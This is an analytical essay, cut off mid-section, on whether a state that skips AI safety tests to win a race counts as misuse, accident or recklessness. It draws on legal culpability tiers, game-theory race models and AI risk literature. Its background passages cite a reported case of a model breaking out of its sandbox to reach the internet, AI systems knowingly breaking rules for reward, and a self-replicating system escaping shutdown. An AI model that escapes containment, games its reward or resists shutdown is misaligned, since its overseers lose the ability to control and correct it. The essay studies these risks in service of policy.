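# Reckless AI racing between states, between deliberate misuse and accident

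## Background: misuse, accident and the state that takes a known risk

A state races recklessly when, in developing advanced artificial intelligence, it knowingly accepts a serious and avoidable risk to others so as not to fall behind a rival. The state does not want the harm. It usually takes the risk by cutting corners, which means skipping, shortening or overriding a safety measure it knew about and could have used. Its motive is race pressure, the incentive to take more risk because a rival may develop the technology first.

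Discussions of AI risk usually call intended harm "misuse" and unintended harm an "accident". A state that knowingly risks harm it does not intend falls awkwardly between the two, and an official or treaty drafter who picks the wrong term is likely to pick the wrong remedy.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, an intelligence service might use an AI system to break into a neighbouring country's power grid and cut off the electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that draws on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that attackers with links to states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

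An accident is unintended harm from an AI system, whether or not anyone was careless. Suppose the two countries share a grid, and one runs its half on control software that an AI system wrote. The software has a bug that no engineer catches, and the neighbour loses power. The blackout is the same as before, but this time nobody intended it. It is an accident whether the operator tested the software for a year or never tested it.

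Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. In the case considered here, a state laboratory trains a system that copies itself onto computers abroad, some of which run the neighbour's grid, and then finds it cannot shut the copies down. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about whether that could happen. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. It would require three things: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the access it needs. People decide the setting directly, but testing is one of the main ways they learn about the ability and the tendency, which is why skipped tests matter in what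 follows.

The same survey judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after one of its models broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which developers run a model) and reached the internet. OpenAI was still able to pause training, so this was a near miss at most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites the investigations into a hacking incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the score that training teaches a system to maximise.

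Loss of control overlaps with misuse and accident because it describes an event, while they describe what people intended. If somebody built or instructed a system to escape human control, that would be misuse. The more common worry is that a system escapes without anyone telling it to, which would be an accident. An official who knows only that a state lost control of a system therefore cannot tell how to judge that state. The survey's third category, systemic risk, does not settle this either. It covers the effects of wide use, such as lost jobs, and differs from structural risk, which comes from the incentives of a situation regardless of who is in it.

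### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers have long needed finer distinctions than "deliberate" and "accidental". The best-known set is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures. It recognises four guilty states of mind, in descending order of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to *MPC culpability definitions*, a casebook chapter for law students, these were meant to replace older words such as "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. The word "irresponsible" would create much the same problem in a treaty.

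Many states adopted the template with small changes. Pennsylvania's version, *General requirements of culpability*, uses the plainer word "intentionally" for the highest level of fault. Below the four states of mind is strict liability, where fault does not matter. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the four for every felony and misdemeanour, but a person can be guilty of a lesser offence, called a "violation", without any of them.

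The rungs are easiest to compare if the act stays the same, so throughout the table a roofer throws old tiles down into a street and one hits somebody.

| Rung | State of mind | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The harm is the aim | He sees a man he hates and throws the tile at him |
| Knowledge | The harm is not the aim, but it is practically certain | He only wants the roof clear, and tips the whole pile onto a packed pavement |
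| Recklessness | He is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason | He knows that people pass every few minutes, but he is behind schedule and throws without looking |
| Negligence | He is unaware of the risk and ought to have been aware | It never crosses his mind that there is a pavement below |
| Strict liability | Irrelevant | He fenced off the pavement and checked it twice; a tile bounces over the fence, and the local law makes him pay anyway |

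Recklessness needs a fuller definition than the table gives. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. Recklessness differs from negligence because the person is aware of the risk, and from knowledge because they think the harm may happen but are not almost certain that it will. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "substantial". Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on the reason for taking it. An ambulance driver and a joyrider may run the same red light at the same speed, both fully aware of the danger, but only the joyrider is reckless. A state that cites competition as its reason for taking a known risk is in effect claiming that the risk is justified, as the ambulance driver's is.

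Tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, uses most of the same terms but relies more on the less demanding standards. Most claims rest on negligence. Strict liability covers a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Recklessness matters mainly when a court is considering damages that would punish as well as compensate.

None of this binds states. The Code is an American model for trying individual people, each with one mind, whereas officials in one government office may know what those in another do not. The ladder is useful for describing how bad a state's conduct was, but it doesn't settle which rung a rule between states should require.

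### States A and B

Two states, A and B, are equally far along in developing a very powerful AI system. A's scientists tell their government that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 2% if they run all the planned safety tests and 8% if they skip them. A fears that B will pull ahead while the tests are running, so it skips them. Nobody in A wants a catastrophe, and everybody who took part in the decision has seen both figures.

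Skipping the tests quadruples the risk of catastrophe, from 2% to 8%. If a hundred states made A's choice, one would expect about eight catastrophes, about six of which careful testing would have prevented. Even with careful testing, A would still be risking the lives of people in B and in countries that are not racing. Whether any state may take that 2% risk is a separate question from whether A may add six percentage points to it to save time.

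On this ladder, A is reckless, provided that the risk counts as substantial (with a catastrophe at stake, 8% surely does) and that fear of B does not justify it. Catastrophe is not A's aim, which rules out intention, and 8% is far from practical certainty, which rules out knowledge. A has the figures, so it cannot say that it was merely inattentive.

Real governments will not have such precise numbers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Real tests might add much less than six points of safety, or nobody might be able to say how much they add. The hypothetical case is therefore weaker as a forecast, but it still isolates the moral and legal question. People in the industry do give figures of this order for the danger. *Is the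 world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reported that a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. That is one person's judgement about the whole field, so it cannot replace a laboratory's estimate of what one set of tests would achieve.

### Race pressure in 2026

There is fairly broad agreement that the incentive is real. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and that they may face a trade-off between domestic capability and safety measures that slow development, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures. A is in almost exactly this position. However, Bengio and colleagues are describing what states may face, not documenting a case in which a state skipped a test.

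The argument became public in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. ABC News quoted him as writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

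President Donald Trump took the opposite position on the same day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) adds that he thought winning would help to deal with the risks. He allowed that some guardrails were possible but named none. A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026). *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that at the end of the month, even after dinner with Amodei, he still opposed a slowdown, arguing that strict rules could let China overtake.

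Altman and Trump were not quite contradicting each other. Altman's sentence is about *American* competitive pressure, which most naturally means pressure among American companies, and it does not address the rivalry with China. Amodei, while arguing for a slowdown, warned that Chinese companies pulling ahead would create a "significant national security risk". So a person can reject competition as an excuse for a company and still accept it for a country.

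The United States of September 2026 differs from State A in at least three ways. Trump said that his country was ahead "by a lot", whereas State A is neck and neck with its rival. Rendall and colleagues think a race could lower safety standards on both sides, but they find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so American fear of China may be stronger than the facts support. Trump also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", although he denied the same day that he was playing down the concerns. This third difference matters for the ladder because a leader who sincerely disbelieves the warnings is not consciously disregarding a risk and may be only negligent, whereas State A's government accepts its scientists' figures. The motive is still documented in September 2026, when Trump gave a rival's progress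 as his reason for not slowing down.

Developers can also slow down, which bears on whether the risk is avoidable. Superville and Tang reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the company leaders they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Landymore wrote that by the end of November Amodei had delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how well its aims match those its developers intend. This is perhaps the sort of delay that State A is unwilling to risk.

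### How the two framings pull apart

If other governments see A's conduct as misuse, they will watch it, assume that it is hiding things, and threaten penalties, as they would with a state that plans cyberattacks. If they see an accident in the making, they will offer testing methods, expert advice, reports of what went wrong elsewhere, and some assurance that A can admit to problems without being punished. Doing both at once is hard because a state that expects punishment has good reason to hide its test results. Governments that threaten penalties for malice also wrongly assume that A wants to do harm, and they may confirm its belief that it has to win. Those that offer technical help assume that A does not know how to be safe, when it had the tests ready and decided not to run them. A US-China dialogue on AI risk, which the two governments set up that same September, has to work somewhere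 between these two approaches.

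## Deciding whether corner-cutting is misuse, accident or a third thing

State A's officials knew the risk, could have reduced it and went ahead anyway. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about what to call such conduct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that analysts often sort AI risks by intent, into accidents and misuse. Its countermeasures for misuse include vetting customers, strengthening security and disrupting malicious users. For unintended harm, it lists better accountability and studying the causes of past failures. Neither list helps much with State A, because State A is its own customer and its first failure might be a catastrophe.

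### The last step in the causal chain

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made an influential case against the split between accident and misuse. They argued that both terms draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, although earlier steps may offer better chances to intervene.

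The main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off, for reasons that better cameras would not have addressed. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

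Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the wider view "structural" because it considers the incentives around a decision as well as the person who makes it. They argue that in many situations the risk would stay much the same even if one actor behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than who set it off. Their purest case is the European railways of 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody had misused. One prominent account of the First World War's origins, which historians still dispute, is that interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

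The Uber crash is different because one team could probably have prevented the death by leaving the brake on. The engineers were under pressure but still had a choice, as State A does. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, deals with such cases by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. The post said that "accident" also described the Uber crash well. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe, and the post's author largely agreed.

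### The quarrel over "accident"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI safety researcher David Krueger objects to using either word for existential risk ("x-risk"), which covers human extinction and comparable disasters. He argues that calling such a disaster an accident absolves the people who built the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger expects instead that most people, being somewhat selfish, will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

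The post started a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The researcher Steven Byrnes did not see how "accident" absolves anybody, since people are often blamed for accidents, such as a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes through the front door of an IKEA. He also pointed to the presidential commission on the "Accident at Three Mile Island", the partial meltdown of an American nuclear reactor in 1979, which assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to keep the word because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody will have told it to, and he needed a term for the case in which the people who switched the system on did not want that. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

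Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural", the word Krueger preferred, was the one that excused people, because it suggests that the fault lies in the situation and with nobody in particular. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the word "structural", people would conclude that developers simply need to be more careful and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

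Both meanings of "accident" appear in the technical literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda that Krueger mentioned in the exchange, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour from machine-learning systems, including cases where developers specified the wrong objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for harm that occurs despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. Under this narrower definition, harm from State A's corner-cutting could not be an accident, because skipping planned tests is not a reasonable safety practice.

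Byrnes has the better argument about the word "accident". Under his broad definition, an official who hears the word knows that nobody wanted the harm, and the question of blame stays open. But Krueger is right that "accident" and "misuse" don't cover every case, and Byrnes came to agree. Byrnes's own counterexample was a war in which each side orders a powerful AI system to win and the two systems together kill everyone, which he would call neither an accident nor misuse.

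If A's gamble goes wrong, the catastrophe will be an accident. But "accident" describes the harm, and A's decision to skip the tests needs its own name. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), safety engineers distinguish accidents and losses from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss but have not yet done so. A creates a hazard when it cancels the tests, even if no loss ever follows. Reckless racing is therefore a third thing in the sense that it is a kind of conduct, whereas accident and misuse are kinds of harm.

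Tort law has a similar gap. *Recklessness in Tort* (2024) observes that recklessness, unlike negligence, is not the name of a tort category, and that it appears mostly in cases that seem to fall between the established categories. Seb Farquhar, another participant in the LessWrong exchange, likewise placed the disasters Krueger had in mind "between" accident and misuse.

### Developers who do not feel reckless

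In the same exchange, Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger's reply is the part of the debate that treaty drafters most need to take seriously. He wrote that a machine-learning researcher who hears "recklessness risk" may well decide that he isn't responsible because he doesn't feel reckless at work. Bensinger expected people to look for negligent thoughts in their own minds, find none, and conclude that the danger is low. He also thought that arguing over developers' psychology would distract from the properties of the AI system.

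Good evidence supports the psychological half of this. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply to AI companies an idea from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. "Normalization of deviance" means that people repeatedly break a safety norm without anything bad happening, and eventually see the breach as normal. NASA's engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next flight easier to approve, until people who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The managers who approved the last launch sincerely believed it was safe. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp finds a matching problem in American tort law. He argues that people do not process risk in the way that a test of conscious disregard assumes.

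*Challenger* also suggests a way to deal with this difficulty. On the night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol told NASA administrators by teleconference that freezing weather could make the seals fail. NASA overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. The administrators may not have felt reckless, but they had been warned, and an investigator can establish that without knowing what they were thinking. Similarly, if a credible estimate of the risk reached the officials who made a state's decision, other governments should presume that those officials knew the risk. A government that disbelieved the estimate could rebut the presumption by showing its technical reasons. State A could not, because its officials had seen both figures and accepted them.

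This answers Bensinger only in part, because sometimes the warning never arrives. Barkett and colleagues write that at Three Mile Island, people inside the organisation had the relevant information, but it did not reach anyone with the authority and knowledge to act on it. They see the same danger in AI companies, where safety staff, product staff and senior managers have different information and incentives. They also think an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster. A definition of reckless racing will not cover a state that does this, so other rules must.

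It is unclear how common such drift is. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Their account of the 737 MAX also does not quite fit the claim that nobody need be negligent. They write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode those concerns under commercial pressure. This is closer to State A than to a case where managers sincerely thought all was well.

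### State A in the published schemes

The decision tree in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) is the most precise published way to classify State A. It sorts large-scale harms from AI by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. We can classify State A by supposing that the catastrophe has happened and answering these questions in order.

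| Question | Answer for State A | Result if the answer were different |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Yes, A's government and its laboratory | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Yes, which is why they are racing | "Bigger than expected" |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Yes, an 8% chance of catastrophe | "Worse than expected" |
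| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | Weaponization, by criminals or by a state |

The first answer holds because A's government, with its own laboratory, is plainly a unified group, like the company and the military that Critch and Russell give as examples. A defender of A might say that responsibility lies with the race as a whole, but the question is about who created the technology.

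The "no" in the last row puts A under "willful indifference", Critch and Russell's label for creators who allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing a primary goal, such as profit or influence. The category falls between "worse than expected", where the harm is a mistake, and weaponization, where it is the purpose. This roughly fits A, although "indifference" poorly describes a government that may have agonised over the decision.

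The tree has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, Critch and Russell ask whether the creators were acting for a government only after establishing that they meant harm, so a state that means none gets the same label as a company. Their example is a company whose automated system learns to gain users by causing problems that only the company's tools can solve. Second, the remedies they discuss are professional codes, audits and regulators, which might restrain a company, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, there is no authority above countries to impose regulation on them.

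The more serious weakness is that the tree does not account for whether the creators could have reduced the risk. Even if A had run every test, it would have expected a 2% chance of catastrophe. That is surely a substantial risk, so A would still have fallen under willful indifference. A state that faced an 8% risk and could not reduce it would fall there too. An official who relied on the tree alone could not tell a state that cut corners from one that did everything it could.

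In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give AI races a category of their own. They assign a type of cause to each of four sources of catastrophe: malicious use is intentional, AI races are "environmental/structural", organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs (systems that escape human control) are internal. To show how a race affects a government's choices, they imagine military leaders who face a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they go ahead and a 99% chance of losing a war if they do not. Such leaders might rationally accept a risk of human extinction that would otherwise be unthinkable.

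This scheme has some support among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, also lists "competitive dynamics" as a separate risk and applies it to "state-like actors" as well as developers. The scheme is useful for deciding where to intervene, because a race calls for coordination between the racers and terrorism does not. But it is too broad for judging conduct. The race category in Hendrycks and colleagues covers cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and the automation of jobs, and it would include careful states as well as careless ones, since both are under pressure. They mention recklessness in the chapter on malicious use, where their example is a research team that releases a biological AI system to everyone in the hope of speeding up science, and so makes a weapon easier to build. The example fits poorly in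 that chapter because the team means no harm.

### A four-part test

What the existing schemes lack can be written as a short test. A state that is developing advanced AI, and does not want to fall behind a rival, races recklessly if all four of these are true:

1. Its conduct creates or adds to a serious risk to others.
2. It knew of that risk.
3. It had a precaution available that would have reduced the risk, and did not take it.
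4. It had no adequate justification for leaving the precaution out.

Spelling out the elements of recklessness is safer than relying on the word "reckless". Rapp reports that Anglo-American judges have been unable to interpret the term precisely for two hundred years. States that share no courts would probably do worse.

How "serious" a risk is depends on both the probability and the size of the harm. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people outside A, and skipping the tests raises its probability from 2% to 8%. That adds 60,000 expected deaths. The corner-cutting should be judged by this increase, because the 2% risk would remain even after full testing.

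Dangerous work counts as cutting corners only when a precaution was available. The Uber engineers had a working brake and turned it off. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained*, a page on California's jury instructions, quotes a 2016 ruling by a court in the state about a university hospital accused of having too few staff. The court held that a jury may regard knowingly breaking staffing rules to save money, to the detriment of patients, as different in kind from simple negligence. A hospital that does this knows what staffing the rules require, much as A knew which tests it had planned.

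State A's case depends on justification, since fear of B was its only reason for skipping the tests.

### Four versions of State A

The test is easier to judge on cases that differ in one respect at a time. In each case below, the system that A builds has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| State A | Serious risk | Knew of it | Precaution available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | Yes | No | Yes | Not reckless racing, though perhaps negligent |
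| Knew, but had no safer method | Yes | Yes | No | Not reckless racing; whether it should build at all is still open |
| Knew and skipped the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reckless racing, unless fear of B justifies it |
| Wanted a weapon and also skipped the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reckless racing on the same condition, and misuse too if it uses the weapon to do harm |

If A did not know the risk, because its scientists never calculated it and its government assumed the tests were a formality, it needs technical help more than accusations. But if the government told its scientists not to calculate the risk because it did not want the answer on paper, it suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. Other states should treat that as knowledge, because otherwise governments would benefit from staying ignorant.

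The case where A has no safer method is the hardest of the four, because anyone can always take the precaution of not building the system. Krueger made this point in reply to Byrnes, who had described AI safety as a matter of finding and following the right technical manual. Krueger argued that if countries coordinate well, they can forgo dangerous technologies more or less indefinitely. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put off such AI forever, though he thought it might be feasible to buy some time.

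If abstaining counts as a precaution, every state at the frontier has failed to take one, including a State A that ran all its tests, so the requirement cannot distinguish between these states. It is better to count only measures that a state could take while still developing the system. Delay counts when there is something to wait for, such as a test that researchers expect to have ready in six months. Under this reading, the second State A did not cut corners. That does not make an 8% chance of catastrophe acceptable, so a treaty meant to prevent such gambles needs a limit on total risk as well as a rule against skipping precautions.

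In the original case, A knew the risk and skipped its tests. This case clearly meets the first three conditions, so a critic can ask A's government directly why it skipped the tests, given that it had both the tests and the figures.

The last version shows why a state should not get a single label. Suppose A wants the system in order to cripple B's power grid, and also skips the tests. This case falls under "state weaponization" in Critch and Russell's tree, a label that leaves out the skipped tests. Yet the weapon might escape A's control before anyone has used it. The harm to B, and to countries with no part in the quarrel, would then be an accident caused by reckless conduct. Other governments therefore have two problems, because persuading A to give up the attack would not make its system any safer, and even perfect testing would not remove the threat of attack.

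### Is the category redundant?

Reckless racing is a judgement about A's choice, so the category still adds something even if incentives fully explain why A made that choice. An explanation of the choice does not show that A had no alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes close to the opposing view, that incentives make a separate category unnecessary, when it notes that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms instead of starting a disaster by itself. That seems right as an account of causes, since the escaped system or failed test does the damage directly and the race is an earlier cause.

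How much A's choice mattered depends on what B would have done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its co-authors, describes structural risks as harms for which "no single agent is at fault", and more exactly as harms that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. One can roughly work out whether A's extra risk is structural in this sense. Assume that B's system is as dangerous as A's, that only the first system finished can cause the catastrophe, and that A is certain to finish first if it skips its tests. Let *p* be the chance that B overtakes A if A runs its tests, and *q* the chance that B has skipped its own tests if it overtakes A. If A runs its tests, the world faces a risk of 2% + (6% × *p* × *q*).

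If B is certain to overtake and certain to cut corners, the total is 8%, the same as if A had skipped its tests. The risk is then wholly structural, and A's restraint achieves nothing. If each chance is one in two, the total is 3.5%, so A's choice accounts for 4.5 of the six extra points. A government that calls its risk structural is claiming that *p* and *q* are both close to one, and it should have evidence for that. People under similar pressure do behave differently. Anthropic, racing against other companies, delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. If so, firms under pressure still know what they are doing.

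A structural remedy needs the category in any case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want states to change their behaviour together through shared norms and institutions. They say this takes agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and credible punishment for states that cross them. Someone therefore has to define what conduct crosses the line. "Being in a race" can't be the definition, because it applies to both sides whatever they do.

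The other argument for calling the category redundant is that only the outcome matters. Bensinger comes close to this view when he considers someone who tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align the system. He would classify the result as an accident, because what you wanted from an AI is irrelevant if you are completely unable to get it. He is right for an engineer working on containment, since the disaster will unfold in much the same way whatever the system's makers intended.

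But an official who waited for outcomes would judge badly. State A's gamble avoids catastrophe 92 times in 100, and in those cases the official would find nothing wrong. The official would also condemn the careful state in the two cases out of 100 where full testing fails to prevent the catastrophe. After a catastrophe, there might be no one left to judge. Intentions also help to predict what a state will do next. If B credibly agreed to wait while A ran its tests, A would have little reason to skip them if it was only afraid of losing. If A wanted the weapon, it might run the tests too, but it would then have a working weapon.

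## Judging whether competition excuses the risk

State A skipped its tests because it feared that B would pull ahead during testing. Its government might defend the decision by saying that the other side would have done the same. That claim could be an explanation of why A acted, a mitigating factor that gives us a reason to blame A less, or a justification, which would mean that A was right. Only a justification would clear A under the four-part test for reckless racing, and it is by far the hardest of the three to establish.

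### A race in numbers

Suppose each state values winning the race at 100 and a catastrophe at −300. If both states are careful, or both cut corners, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, it wins 70% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful and rises by six percentage points for each state that cuts corners, because each state's system adds its own danger regardless of who wins.

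A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of catastrophe times 300. If both states are careful, each gets 50 − 6 = 44.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 44, B gets 44 (2% risk) | A gets 6, B gets 46 (8% risk) |
| A cuts corners | A gets 46, B gets 6 (8% risk) | A gets 8, B gets 8 (14% risk) |

A gains 2 by cutting corners whatever B does. It gets 46 instead of 44 if B doesn't cut corners, and 8 instead of 6 if B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and end up with 8 each, when they could have had 44 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

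A's net gain of 2 is the 20 it gains from a better chance at the prize minus the 18 it loses from its share of the extra risk. The same decision leaves B worse off by 38. Countries outside the race have no chance of the prize. If one of them would also lose 300 in a catastrophe, its expected loss is 6 when both racers are careful and 42 when neither is.

In this example, "the other side would have done it" does little to excuse A. A gains the same 2 whether or not B cuts corners, so A would have skipped its tests even if it had known that B was running its own. A also adds the same six points of risk either way, since any dangerous system B built would exist in addition to A's.

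The dilemma also depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with losing. If the harm to A were greater than 333, A's share of the extra risk would outweigh the prize, and A should run its tests whatever B did. With these odds, a government that cuts corners while believing it is risking human extinction must think losing the race is at least 30% as bad as extinction.

The gain is so small that any expected penalty above 2 reverses the choice. With an expected penalty of 3, a lone corner-cutter gets 43, which is worse than 44, and a state that copies a corner-cutting rival gets 5, which is worse than 6. If other states would catch A only one time in ten, the penalty itself must be above 20.

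### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early and influential model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

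A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The model has an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and that skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a team trims its safety a little, it becomes more likely to win but its victory becomes more dangerous. These effects balance when

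safety = 1 / (number of teams × enmity),

up to the maximum of 1. Two teams with an enmity of 1 therefore choose a safety level of one half, and disaster is as likely as not. With four such teams, the chance of disaster is 75%. In a larger field each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory dangerous. Halve the enmity between two teams and they take every precaution.

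Armstrong and colleagues point out that, more surprisingly, the risk rises when every team knows how skilled the others are. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by being less careful. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so it takes no precautions when the teams are tied. With two teams the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

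That looks like a good defence for State A, which is in a dead heat with B, but the model leaves out options that states have. Its teams choose once and simultaneously, so they cannot wait, negotiate or respond to what a rival does.

### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which two states can wait before deploying a technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. Deployment is safe at the top level of knowledge. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by its enmity, a number between 0 and 1, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

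In the central result of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that has fallen behind gambles if it is very hostile to the leader and has a decent chance of winning. It waits if it is only moderately hostile, or if its technology is too weak to give it much hope. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys at the limit of its knowledge and a 1% chance if it stays one level below. A laggard on the bottom level has only the 11% option. If the laggard gambles, the leader may take more risk itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

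If the laggard catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1% risk. So when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, a close race is safer than an uneven one. The opposite happens in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The difference comes from the option to wait. A state level with its rival has a fair chance of winning with a version it understands, so it has less need to gamble.

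This weakens A's defence, because A is level with B rather than desperately behind, and that should have made it more willing to test. But where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so their result describes how well such a race could go and is not a prediction.

They also find that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys at the limit of its knowledge if doing so carries a risk above about 20%. If research brings that risk below about 17%, both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge at every stage of the race.

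The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose researchers share a technique that halves the extra risk from cutting corners, from six percentage points per state to three. A state that cuts corners alone now gets 70 − 15 = 55, so its gain over being careful rises from 2 to 11. If both states were going to cut corners anyway, the technique helps both, because the risk falls from 14% to 8% and each state gets 26 instead of 8. But if an expected penalty of 5 had been keeping both careful, it is now too small to deter them, so both cut corners and the risk rises from 2% to 8%. The expected penalty would have to exceed 11 to prevent this. A technique that reduced the 2% baseline risk would not cause this problem, because the gain from cutting corners would stay at 2.

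### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Defenders of A will say that the race made it skip the tests, while critics will say that it ignored the danger to everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes in a model of three competing AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing and about 4% under the common rule.

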